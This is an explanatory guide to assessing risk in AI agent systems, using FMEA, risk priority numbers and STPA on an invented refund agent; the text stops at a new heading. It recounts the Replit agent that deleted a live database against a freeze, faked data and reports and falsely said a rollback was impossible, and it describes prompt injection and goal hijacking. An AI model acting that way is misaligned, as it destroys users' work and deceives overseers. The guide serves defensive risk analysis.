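# Risk assessment for AI agent systems: finding where they can fail and building in self-assessment

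## How an agent system works and what counts as a failure

Risk assessment means working out in advance how a system can fail, how likely each failure is and how much harm it would do, so that the people responsible can decide whether to use the system and what safeguards it needs. Engineers used these methods for aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone applied them to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, a software tool carries it out, and the result informs the next choice. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and manage accounts, often without anyone checking each action.

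A mistake can do more harm when no person is involved at each step. Someone who reads a false statement from a chatbot can usually check it before relying on it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent with access to a financial account or a clinical system can turn the same mistake into an action that is hard to reverse, and can repeat it before a person notices. Developers try to limit the damage through outside monitoring and self-assessment. Self-assessment covers any judgement an agent system makes of its own work, such as a stated confidence, a check of the finished result or a report that something went wrong. It takes few extra resources because the agent is already running, but its usefulness depends on how accurate those judgements are.

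### The loop and its parts

The model only produces text. An ordinary program sends it one long document containing standing instructions, the user's request, a description of each available tool and a record of everything done so far. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The program reads the call, runs the tool, adds the result to the document and sends the whole document back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit on the number of actions. Syed and colleagues' definition of an agentic system also requires that human oversight happen far less often than the system's actions.

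Take as an illustration an online retailer with a refund agent (the retailer and all figures about it are invented). A customer writes that a pair of €80 headphones arrived broken. The agent takes six steps:

1. It reads the request.
2. It retrieves the order.
3. It looks up the refund policy.
4. It computes the amount.
5. It issues the refund.
6. It notifies the customer.

A run is one attempt at such a task, from request to final result. Its trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results. The agent system includes the instructions, tools, memory, data sources, checks and people around the model, as well as the agent itself, and something can go wrong in any of them.

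| Part | In the refund example | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The retailer's standing rules for the agent | Two rules conflict for sale items |
| Model | The language model that writes each next action | It invents an order number |
| Planning | The order of the six steps | The payment goes out before the policy lookup |
| Memory | Notes from earlier messages and cases | A previous customer's details carry over |
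| Retrieved data | The order record, the policy page, the customer's message | The policy page is out of date |
| Tools | Order database, payment service, email | The payment service times out after paying, and a retry pays again |
| Permissions | The accounts and amounts that the payment service accepts | The agent's login allows any amount |
| Handoffs between agents | A first agent sorts requests and passes refunds on | Its summary leaves out one of two items |
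| Stopping rule | The run ends after the notification or after 20 actions | The run reaches 20 actions with the refund half done |
| Checks | A comparison of the refund with the order total | The check reads the same wrong record |
| Human reviewer | A person approves refunds above €500 | The person approves without reading |

Instructions and permissions both limit what an agent does, but in different ways. An instruction is text in the document that the model reads, and the model may not follow it. A permission is enforced by the software, which blocks a forbidden call whatever the model writes. Retrieved data enters the same document as the instructions, and current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, which Syed and colleagues describe as a basic weakness. A customer who writes "the manager has approved a double refund" in a complaint may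 therefore change what the agent does. When an attacker plants such text on purpose, it is called prompt injection.

Words like "planning" come from human work and can mislead. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use them but caution that an agent "plans" in the sense that it produces output people would associate with planning if a human had produced it. The same caution applies when an agent's output contains an apology or an explanation of its motives.

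### Faults, errors and failures

An assessor needs to distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect or weakness in part of the system. An error is a wrong state that the fault produces while the system runs. A failure occurs when the system delivers something other than what it should.

Suppose the tool that fetches orders converts delivery times to the wrong time zone. This fault may sit in the code for months. Then one evening it puts a delivery date in the agent's record that is a day too early, which is an error. If the customer is on day 12 of a 30-day return period, the error has no effect. If she is on day 30, the agent refuses a refund she is entitled to, and the system has failed. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examined 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and found that incorrect time values typically came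 from unsuitable date and time conversions. It also concluded that many faults are hard to trace because weak error handling and sparse logs hide the cause of the failure.

The customer on day 30 has also experienced a silent failure, which is a failed run that ends normally and reports success. The retailer's records show a closed case and a polite email. There is no alert, so the retailer learns of the failure only if she complains.

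Before anything has gone wrong, an assessor looks for failure modes and hazards. A failure mode is a specific way a step can go wrong, such as "the agent issues the refund twice". A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss someone cares about. If the agent can pay any amount to any account and no person sees the payments, the retailer has a hazard, even when every refund is correct.

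### Risk, and what an average score leaves out

A failure mode becomes a risk once someone assigns it a probability and a severity. Reid and colleagues make this distinction using ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, which divides risk assessment into identification (what could happen?), analysis (what can we measure about its likelihood and impact?) and evaluation (is the risk acceptable?). They leave severity out of their analysis because it depends heavily on where an organisation uses the system.

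Where losses can share one unit, such as money, the simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply and add. If failure mode *i* occurs with probability *pᵢ* in a run and costs *sᵢ* when it does, the expected loss per run is

*R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ*

A run with two failures counts for both. An average success score leaves out the severity terms *s* and combines all the probability terms *p* into one number. Suppose the retailer compares two versions of its agent over 10,000 runs. Version A succeeds in 97% of them, and each of its 300 failures is a missing email that costs €2 of staff time, or €600 in all. Version B succeeds in 98%. Of its 200 failures, 190 are missing emails and ten are payments to the wrong account, which cost €400 each. Version B has the better score, but its failures cost €380 + €4,000 = €4,380, about seven times as much as Version A's.

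Testing may not reveal the difference either. The wrong-account payment happens once in 1,000 runs, so about 90% of 100-run tests would not include one (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

Published benchmarks have the same limitation on a larger scale. SWE-bench tests agents on real software issues, and WebArena tests them on web navigation. Syed and colleagues note that well-known benchmarks like these measure what agents can accomplish on those tasks, but do not by themselves measure resistance to attack or behaviour over long tasks. A rising score also does not guarantee that an agent succeeds consistently, since reliability has risen less than accuracy.

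Expected loss treats a thousand small losses and one ruinous loss as equal if the totals are the same, so assessors also consider what kind of harm a failure does. Syed and colleagues rate severity by the scope of the harm, whether anyone can reverse it, how independently the agent was acting and whether someone could detect the failure before harm occurred. Their ratings are illustrative judgements that have not been validated against data. On their four-level scale of uses, managing financial accounts falls in the "high" tier, where harm is significant but recoverable, and the refund agent fits best there.

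### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it in ordinary language. After about nine days, the agent deleted his application's live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had already declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Most of the details come only from Lemkin, and The Stack, a technology news site, noted that he had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also thought the word "production" overstated the status of what was plainly a quick trial project.

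The main steps are still clear enough to follow through the loop. The agent queried the database and got empty results. These can have several causes, including a faulty query, so a cautious next action would have been to stop and ask. Instead, the agent issued destructive commands. SaaStr's own account says that Lemkin had warned against changes eleven times in capital letters, but these warnings were all instructions. The permissions allowed the deletion because Replit applications at that time used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The database tool then carried out the command as written. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval, but no software blocked the command until he approved it.

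By the definitions above, the shared database was a hazard from the first day of the project, before anything had gone wrong. A model that ignores an instruction can delete live data only if somebody has given it access to that data, so the machine-made classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which lists the AI as the main cause, is incomplete.

The agent's statements about its own work were unreliable before and after the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports and had misreported a software test. If his description is right, these were silent failures. After the deletion, the agent reported that a rollback, a return to an earlier saved version, was impossible and that it had destroyed every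 version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback and it worked. SaaStr attributes the false statement to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. The Stack pointed out that the public quick-start guide described rollbacks, including database changes, so Lemkin could have looked it up.

The agent also confessed, writing "I destroyed months of work in seconds", and when asked, it scored the severity of its actions out of 100. Press reports repeated its statement that it had "panicked". None of this is evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model generated the confession in reply to an angry user, just as it generated the false claim about the rollback. Lemkin could not tell from the wording which to believe. He later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

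Replit's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which did not rely on the agent's judgement. It began doing this over the following weekend, and according to SaaStr the new default confined the agent to development databases. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and announced a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them. SaaStr doubted that this mode amounted to an enforceable freeze. Lemkin reported that on 20 July the agent had broken a freeze again within seconds.

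### Who requires an assessment

The European Union's AI Act requires assessment of systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 9 covers risk management and Article 14 covers human oversight. Article 72, on monitoring after sale, requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72*). The European Commission's *Recital 155* extends this, where relevant, to interaction with other AI systems, which would cover handoffs between agents.

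The duties on risk management and human oversight are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they would have taken effect in August 2026. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72, which covers monitoring after sale, appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 113*, which sets the dates, postpones the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, but Article 72 is in a different chapter. It would still have little to apply to until the classification rules take effect.

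The refund agent probably falls outside all three duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, creditworthiness, insurance pricing and law enforcement among the areas in Annex III, and refunds resemble none of them. The retailer must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, a duty in force since August 2026. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It covers AI systems in general, so a retailer could apply it to a refund agent, but it was not written specifically for agents.

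## Listing failures step by step: failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system piece by piece and lists how each piece could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, dates the idea to 1949 and traces its first description to a United States military standard. Ford brought the method to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too.

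The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), known as MIL-STD-1629A, describes the military version in full. It covers hardware and explicitly excludes software. An analyst can list physical parts and how each one breaks, or list functions and how each one could go unfulfilled. The second approach still suits an agent well, because "issue the refund" is a function whether a clerk, a script or a language model performs it.

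### From steps to failure modes

The team first divides the process into steps. The refund agent has six, from reading the request to notifying the customer. The team then writes down what each step must do, precisely enough that two people would agree on whether it had failed. For the fifth step this could be "pay the approved amount, once, within a day, to the account that paid for the order". Every way the step could fail to meet that requirement is a failure mode.

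For each failure mode, the team records the effect, the cause and the existing ways to detect it. Under MIL-STD-1629A, they record the effect at three levels. If the policy page is out of date, for example, the local effect is a wrong return period in the agent's record. At the next level up, the agent concludes that the customer has no claim. The end effect is that the retailer refuses a refund it owes. Severity depends on the worst potential consequence, which may be much worse than the usual one. The worksheet also has a column for "compensating provisions", which are design features or human actions that limit the damage, such as a cap on payments.

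People tend to notice the failures they have seen before, so analysts use prompts to help them find others. In hazard and operability studies, chemical engineers examine a plant design by combining each flow with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". The same method works on an agent's steps if the team adapts the words a little. Here are the adapted words for the fifth step.

| Guide word | Failure mode when issuing the refund |
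|---|---|
| None | The agent closes the case without paying |
| More | It pays €160 for €80 headphones |
| Less | It pays €60 |
| Wrong | It pays a different customer |
| Late | It pays three weeks after approval |
| Repeated | It pays twice |

MIL-STD-1629A has a similar checklist of typical failure conditions, including premature operation, intermittent operation, failure to stop on time and degraded output. "Premature" is worth adding to the six words above, since an agent can pay before looking up the policy.

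Guide words only help the team find departures from the function as they wrote it. If a customer lies about the broken headphones, the agent can still pay the approved amount, once, on time and to the right account, and the team won't find the problem with any of the six words. To find it, the team first has to add "for a valid claim" to the description of an earlier step.

According to the standard's foreword, the greatest criticism of the method is its limited use in improving designs, mainly because analysts worked too late and apart from the designers. The retailer should therefore fill in the worksheet before giving the agent a login to the payment service.

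### Scoring the refund agent

An FMEA can run to hundreds of rows, so the team needs an order of work. The traditional way is to score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and multiply the scores into a risk priority number:

*RPN = S × O × D*

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. A higher detection score means a failure is harder to catch, and a 10 means existing checks have almost no chance of catching it. Organisations may write their own scoring tables. The retailer scores severity as 3 for a nuisance, 6 for a customer losing money she is owed, and 9 for serious harm to an outsider or a breach of the law. It scores occurrence as 2 for a failure that happens in about 1 run in 1,000, 4 for about 1 in 200, and 6 for about 1 in 50. Its detection score is the number of times out of ten that its checks would miss the failure.

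| Step | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing detection | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read request | Overlooks the second of two broken items | Customer gets half of what she is owed | Long message | Customer complaint | 4 | 5 | 9 | 180 |
| 2. Retrieve order | Fetches the order of a customer with the same name | Later steps use wrong data | Search by name | Software compares email addresses | 7 | 3 | 2 | 42 |
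| 3. Look up policy | Applies an old policy | Retailer refuses a valid claim | Nobody updated the page | Customer complaint | 6 | 4 | 9 | 216 |
| 4. Compute amount | Uses the list price instead of the sale price | Overpayment | Discount sits in a separate field | Comparison with order total, which misses orders of several items | 4 | 4 | 5 | 80 |
| 5. Issue refund | Pays the wrong customer | Money and personal data reach a stranger | Account details carry over from an earlier case | Software compares the account name with the order | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
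| 5. Issue refund | Pays twice | Retailer loses €80 | Payment service times out after paying, and the agent retries | Payment service rejects repeated reference numbers | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
| 6. Notify customer | Sends a badly worded notice | Customer writes again to ask what it means | Free text | Rule looks for an amount and a date | 3 | 6 | 4 | 72 |

The top two rows are useful. Refusing a valid claim and overlooking an item are both silent failures, and their detection scores of 9 put them far ahead of everything else in the table. But refunding the wrong customer, the most severe failure, ranks second from last. Its score is 9 × 2 × 3 = 54, below the badly worded notice at 3 × 6 × 4 = 72.

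### What is wrong with the product

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective". Its first objection is that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. For example, a wrong payment with a severity of 9 scores three times as high as a confusing email with a severity of 3, but it costs the retailer €400, about 200 times the €2 of staff time the email takes.

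The order of the two failures reverses when the retailer uses actual rates and costs. The expected loss per run is the failure's rate, times the share that the checks miss, times its cost. This is 0.001 × 0.3 × €400 = €0.12 for the wrong payment and 0.02 × 0.4 × €2 = €0.016 for the notice, so the failure with the lower priority number has 7.5 times the expected loss.

Very different failures can also get the same number. Barsalou compares scores of 10, 6 and 2 with scores of 2, 6 and 10. Both multiply to 120, although the first set describes a threat to life with excellent detection and the second a defect that customers would hardly notice. The scale also has large gaps, since only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and none between 900 and 1,000.

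The effect of a one-point increase depends on which score rises. For the wrong payment, an extra point adds 6 to the product if it is for severity, 18 if it is for detection and 27 if it is for occurrence. The product is therefore least sensitive to severity, the score that makes this failure serious. This matters most when a company requires action only above a set threshold, which Barsalou advises against. With a threshold of 100, the retailer would fix the first and third steps but not the wrong payment.

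### Putting severity first

The simplest remedy is a rule that overrides the risk priority number. Quality Digest (2020) describes an earlier practice in the car industry that required attention to any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its risk priority number. Under this rule, the refund to the wrong customer goes to the top of the list.

The Automotive Industry Action Group in the United States and its German counterpart, the VDA, have since replaced the risk priority number with action-priority tables in a joint handbook (AIAG, 2019). A team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and gets a rating of high, medium or low. For a high rating, the team must make an improvement or document why it is leaving things as they are. For a medium rating it should do one or the other, and for a low rating it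 doesn't have to do either. VDA QMC's *AIAG and VDA-FMEA-Handbook* (2023) also requires the team to confirm that its improvements worked.

The tables separate Barsalou's two failures with an RPN of 120, rating the threat to life high and the trivial defect low. But they do not make every severe failure a high priority. A failure that scores 9 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 7 for detection rates high, in a row that covers detection scores of 7 to 10. The retailer's wrong payment has a detection score of 3, so it falls in a different row. A retailer that wants someone to examine every failure of severity 9 still needs the older rule.

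Using action priority does not necessarily mean more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and compared the action priority tables with an RPN threshold of 100. The number of required actions did not change when he counted both high and medium ratings, and it fell when he counted only high ones. The simulation does not show how real teams score or whether the actions prevent more harm.

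Another approach drops the ten-point scales. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard on system safety, has four severity levels with written criteria.

| Level | Harm to people | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to under $10 million |
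| Marginal | Injury or illness with at least one lost work day | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness without a lost work day | Under $100,000 |

Each severity level has its own criteria for environmental damage. A matrix combines severity with probability, which ranges from "frequent" to "improbable", to rate the risk as high, serious, medium or low. The risk of a catastrophic outcome is always rated at least medium unless the designers have eliminated the hazard.

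Every row in the retailer's table would be negligible on this scale, because even the worst costs only a few hundred euros. The standard allows tailored definitions with formal approval, and a retailer could likewise set its own limits. The retailer should also decide whether severity refers to one refund or to everything that could go wrong before someone intervenes, since 250 wrong payments of €400 each would cost €100,000.

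For software, MIL-STD-882E combines severity with how much control the software has, because it states that the probability of a software failure is hard to determine and cannot be based on historical data. The most demanding category covers software that acts when nobody and nothing could detect a problem and intervene in time. In the second category, independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene. In the third, someone or something else must complete the command, and there are independent backups. For a critical outcome, software in the third category requires less analysis than software in the first, but it still requires in-depth safety testing.

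This suits an agent better than an occurrence score does, because the retailer knows whether a payment goes out without a check but may not know how often its agent will pay the wrong customer. The most demanding category also requires an analysis of the code, which helps less here because reading the program around a language model does not show what the model will write.

The standard also ranks remedies by effectiveness. Eliminating the hazard by design comes first, followed by design changes that reduce the risk, engineered safety features, warning devices, and finally signs, procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, it advises against relying on the last group alone. An instruction in an agent's prompt belongs in that group, because the agent may not follow it. Lemkin's code freeze in the Replit case also belonged there, while separating the databases was a design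 change.

### What changes when the system is an agent

A mechanical part of a given design fails at a fairly stable rate, so last year's records help to set this year's occurrence score. An agent's failure rates can shift when the supplier updates the model, or when someone edits the instructions or changes a tool. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence about reliability expires when such changes occur, and that developers must document each change and test the affected parts again. Rare failures require many test runs. To support an occurrence score of 2 for the wrong payment with 95% confidence, the retailer would need about 3,000 runs with no wrong payments (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and would have to repeat them after an update that could affect payments.

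Listing the failure modes is also harder for a free-text notice than for a valve. A valve can stick open, stick closed or leak, and an engineer can hope to cover all the possibilities, but a notice can be wrong in an unlimited number of ways. It may promise a date nobody has agreed to, blame the courier or quote another customer's address. In practice, the retailer can list classes of error by what the text must get right: the recipient, the decision, the amount, the date and any promise. It can also reduce the number of possible errors by having ordinary software fill the amount and date into a template, so that the model writes only a sentence of greeting.

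Detection is the hardest score to set because a silent failure is recorded as a success. The agent's own report of a correct payment should not lower the score unless tests have shown how often such reports are right. An independent check can also mislead. The retailer gave the wrong payment a detection score of 3 because software compares the account name with the order. But if the agent has fetched the wrong order and both names come from that record, the names will always match. The detection score then becomes 10, which raises the risk priority number from 54 to 180.

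Testing is the better way to set the score. The retailer can feed 50 deliberately wrong payments into a test copy of the system. If the checks stop 35, they miss three in ten, and a score of 3 is reasonable for errors of that kind. Under MIL-STD-1629A, the analyst normally treats each failure as the only one in the system, but for an undetectable failure must also consider what happens if a second follows. For example, an old policy page does little harm if staff review every refusal, but more if the list of refusals they receive is also incomplete.

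### Microsoft's list of failure modes for agents

A team with no experience of agents may not think of the right failure modes, however many guide words it uses, but published lists can help. In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, released a list based on an FMEA of current and expected agent systems. According to *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, the team broke agent systems down into five capabilities in which failures were likely: autonomy, observing the environment, acting on it, memory and collaboration with other agents. The team then tested existing systems to induce failures, reviewed code, consulted experts inside the company and interviewed outside developers. Microsoft says the starting catalogue came from red-teaming its own agents.

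The result has 27 failure modes in four groups, based on whether each failure concerns security or safety and whether it is novel or existing. Security failures involve a loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Novel failures are unique to agent systems, and existing failures also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

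| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| **Novel** | Intra-agent responsible AI issues; harms of allocation among several users; organisational knowledge loss; prioritisation that endangers users | Multi-agent jailbreaks; impersonation of an agent; injection of an agent; compromise of an agent; manipulation of agent flow; poisoned agent provisioning |
| **Existing** | Hallucinations; misread instructions; amplified bias; impersonation of users; parasocial relationships; too little transparency and accountability; explanations too unclear for meaningful consent | Cross-domain prompt injection; human-in-the-loop bypass; poisoning or theft of memory; targeted poisoning of a knowledge base; compromised or malicious functions; wrong permissions; excessive agency; weak isolation; exhausted resources; lost data provenance |

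Each entry describes the failure and lists its possible effects, the places where it is likely to occur and sample scenarios. This resembles the left half of an FMEA worksheet. Severity and occurrence depend on the particular system, so the retailer has to add the scores itself.

Sixteen of the list's 27 entries concern security, which reflects who made it. None covers a payment service that times out after paying, so the retailer would have to find the double refund through its own step-by-step analysis. Bryan and colleagues say that the list is not exhaustive and that they left out failures inherited from the underlying models unless agents add something new to them.

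The revision of June 2026 rests on more experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first edition as largely forward-looking and the second as based on twelve months of tests against agents in use. These confirmed some predictions, falsified others and turned up failures that nobody had expected. The revision also responds to the spread of open-source agent software, of agents that operate graphical interfaces, and of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. It adds seven categories:

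- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** an outside component, such as a tool description or prompt template, changes the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** the agent pursues a different goal while appearing to do its task.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** one agent gains authority because another accepts its claims about its identity or permissions.
- **Computer use agent visual attack:** content on a screen misdirects an agent that works through a graphical interface.
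- **Session context contamination:** material from early in a session biases later steps.
- **MCP and plugin abuse:** the agent places unwarranted trust in a tool connection.
- **Capability or architecture disclosure:** the agent reveals how the system works inside.

The red team most consistently exploited human-in-the-loop bypass, in which an action avoids meaningful human approval. The refund agent's worksheet therefore needs separate rows for the ways that "a person approves refunds above €500" can fail. Microsoft recommends that fixed rules, rather than the model, decide when to ask for approval. It also recommends generating the reviewer's summary from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description of them. Otherwise the reviewer is relying on the agent's self-assessment without realising it.

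Microsoft describes these frequencies only in words such as "very high". They come from experts who were trying to cause failures, so they show what a capable attacker can achieve. The retailer cannot turn them into occurrence scores for ordinary customers.

### The AI-FMEA table of 2026

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues, who work in reliability engineering, published a broader table called AI-FMEA. It lists twelve failure modes, each with typical causes, detection signals and engineering controls. They assign each mode to one or more of four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct (whether it acts within its authority), and networks of agents and their governance.

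The table covers ordinary breakdowns that Microsoft's list leaves out. The row on failures of tools and their environment gives timeouts as a cause, and a jump in tool errors or unusually long runs as signals. It would have led the retailer directly to the double refund. The row on drift, which includes changes in policies and documents, gives an error on a sentinel case as one signal. A sentinel case is a test with a known answer that developers repeat regularly. Every morning, the retailer could send its agent a made-up request that the current policy clearly allows. If this reduced the detection score for the old policy page from 9 to 3, the risk priority number would fall from 216 to 72, and a wrong policy would affect a day's customers at most.

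Two other rows bear on self-assessment. Pan and colleagues list overconfidence as a separate failure mode, with confident errors as its signal. If a worksheet lists the agent's stated confidence as a way to detect failures, it should therefore also have a row for that confidence being wrong. They also count unsound reasoning as a failure even when the answer is correct. By that standard, an agent that grants a valid refund based on an invented policy clause has failed. The same clause could lead to a wrong payment in the next case.

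AI-FMEA has no severity, occurrence or detection scores, and it does not trace effects from one level to the next as a military worksheet does. The retailer can use it as a source of candidate rows but still has to fit them to its own six steps. It also has not been tried on an agent. The paper's three case studies concern self-driving cars, an image of a classifier's behavior under accelerated testing, and a simulation of perception errors.

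The two rows on groups of agents fit least well into a step-by-step worksheet. They cover information lost as agents summarise it for each other, and agents settling into conformity or deadlock. Each agent may do its own step acceptably, so the failure may not belong in any single row of the worksheet. Barsalou reports more generally that FMEA does not consider complicated failures caused by several events occurring together.

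## Finding failures that arise between working parts: system-theoretic process analysis

An FMEA examines a system one part at a time, so it can miss a loss that occurs while every part works as designed. Suppose the retailer's payment service accepts refunds during the day and pays them overnight, and the order record shows a refund only after payment. One morning, a customer claims €80 for broken headphones, and the agent correctly issues the refund. That afternoon, she asks again for her money. In a new run, the agent finds a valid claim with no refund on the order, so it issues another €80 under a new reference number. The payment service rejects only repeated reference numbers, so it pays both refunds.

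The retailer's worksheet already had a row for paying twice, but it listed a timeout as the cause and the reference numbers as the safeguard that would catch most cases. Here nothing timed out, and the check worked as designed.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) describes several accidents of this kind. In Washington state, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the device disabled them all, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks cleared the decks. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing parts separately works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, and do not influence each other through feedback loops. An agent by definition fails the last condition, because it uses the result of each action to choose the next.

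System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst works out who or what can act on each part of the system, what information guides those actions, and in what circumstances an action would do harm.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The analyst first asks everyone with a stake in the system what they value, and lists losing each of those things as a loss. The retailer values its money and reputation, and the customer values her money and privacy. The analyst then looks for hazards, the system states that would lead to one of these losses in the worst circumstances, and writes a constraint that rules out each hazard.

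| Hazard | Possible losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1. The retailer pays more on an order than it owes | Retailer's money | Refunds on an order must not exceed the amount owed |
| H2. A valid claim remains unpaid after the promised date | Customer's money, retailer's reputation | The retailer must pay valid claims by the promised date |
| H3. Money or order details go to someone other than the buyer | Retailer's money, customer's privacy | Refunds and order details must go only to the buyer |

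"The agent misreads the message" does not belong in the table, because it describes one part of the system and is only a possible cause of H2. Keeping causes out at this stage makes the analyst less likely to overlook the less obvious ones. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than about seven to ten hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists only eight for a subject as broad as people losing control of advanced AI.

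### Who controls what, and with what feedback

Next the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who can give orders to whom and what information comes back. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that a controller may be a person, a team, a program or an agent based on a language model. One diagram can therefore cover the whole refund system. The table below shows its control structure.

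| Controller | Control action | Acts on | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Sets rules and limits | Agent | Weekly totals and complaints |
| Reviewer | Approves or rejects refunds above €500 | Agent | The agent's summary of the case |
| Agent | Issues refund | Payment service | "Accepted" or an error message |
| Payment service | Transfers money | Customer's bank account | The bank's confirmation or rejection, a day later |

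Two weaknesses are already visible. The bank's answer reaches the payment service but not the agent, which learns only that the service has accepted the refund. The feedback to the reviewer comes from the agent whose work the reviewer is supposed to control.

A control action in the diagram is an order that someone can give, and the analyst does not assume anyone will obey it. In the Replit case, Lemkin could order a code freeze, but the agent could still delete the database.

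Each controller acts on a picture of the system's current state, which Leveson and Thomas call its process model. For a person, this is a mental model. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the document that the program sends to the language model before each action. A pending refund that does not appear in that document cannot affect what the agent does next.

### Testing "issue refund"

The analyst now looks for circumstances in which each control action would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas call control actions in those circumstances unsafe control actions and give four tests for finding them.

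| Test | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The agent issues no refund although the claim is valid | H2 |
| Given when harmful | The agent issues a refund while an earlier one for the same item is pending | H1 |
| | The agent issues a refund although the headphones work | H1 |
| | The agent issues a refund to an account that is not the buyer's | H3 |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The agent issues a €700 refund before the reviewer has decided | H1 |
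| | The agent issues a refund after the promised date | H2 |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | During a product recall, the agent stops after 20 actions with buyers still unpaid | H2 |
| | The agent goes on refunding after the recall has ended | H1 |

The last test applies only to actions that have a duration. A single payment has none, so an analyst could mark the test "not applicable". The handbook recommends checking such entries again. In a recall, for example, the test does apply, because refunding hundreds of buyers takes time and can stop halfway.

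Every entry needs a context, since issuing a refund is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. An analyst who looks for circumstances that make a correct payment harmful will soon think of the dishonest customer's false claim, which the FMEA guide words did not reveal. The context must also describe the actual situation. For example, "while an earlier refund is pending" is a valid context, but "when the agent wrongly takes the order to be unpaid" is a cause, which belongs in the next step.

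Leveson and Thomas say that their four types are provably complete. This claim covers the ways an action can be wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make it wrong. To write the line about the pending refund, for example, the analyst has to know or ask how long a payment takes.

Analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard already exists, because STPA assumes the worst case. In the double refund case, an analyst who crossed out the pending refund, reasoning that the payment service rejects duplicates, would have lost the entry that mattered.

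### Writing the scenarios

For each unsafe control action, the analyst writes loss scenarios describing how it could happen. The controller may break down, its decision process may be flawed, another controller may give it an unsafe instruction, or its picture of the system may be wrong. The double refund is an example of the last, because the order record lags behind the payments by a night.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, another of the handbook's examples, also arose between working parts. Its leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers had expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

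A scenario this detailed usually suggests a remedy. The retailer could add pending refunds to the order record, which gives the agent the missing feedback but still relies on the model to use it. Or the payment service could refuse any refund that would take the total refunded for an item above its price, whatever the reference number. This check works even when the model ignores the record.

The analyst also has to consider correct actions that later go wrong. Suppose the agent issues a valid refund and tells the customer that the money is on its way, but her bank rejects it because she has closed the account. The rejection never reaches the agent. This silent failure comes from the missing feedback that the control structure had already shown.

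To cover attacks, the analyst asks how an adversary could forge, change or block each order and each piece of feedback. For example, a customer could forge an approval by writing in a message that "the manager has approved a double refund".

### A calendar agent and a private appointment

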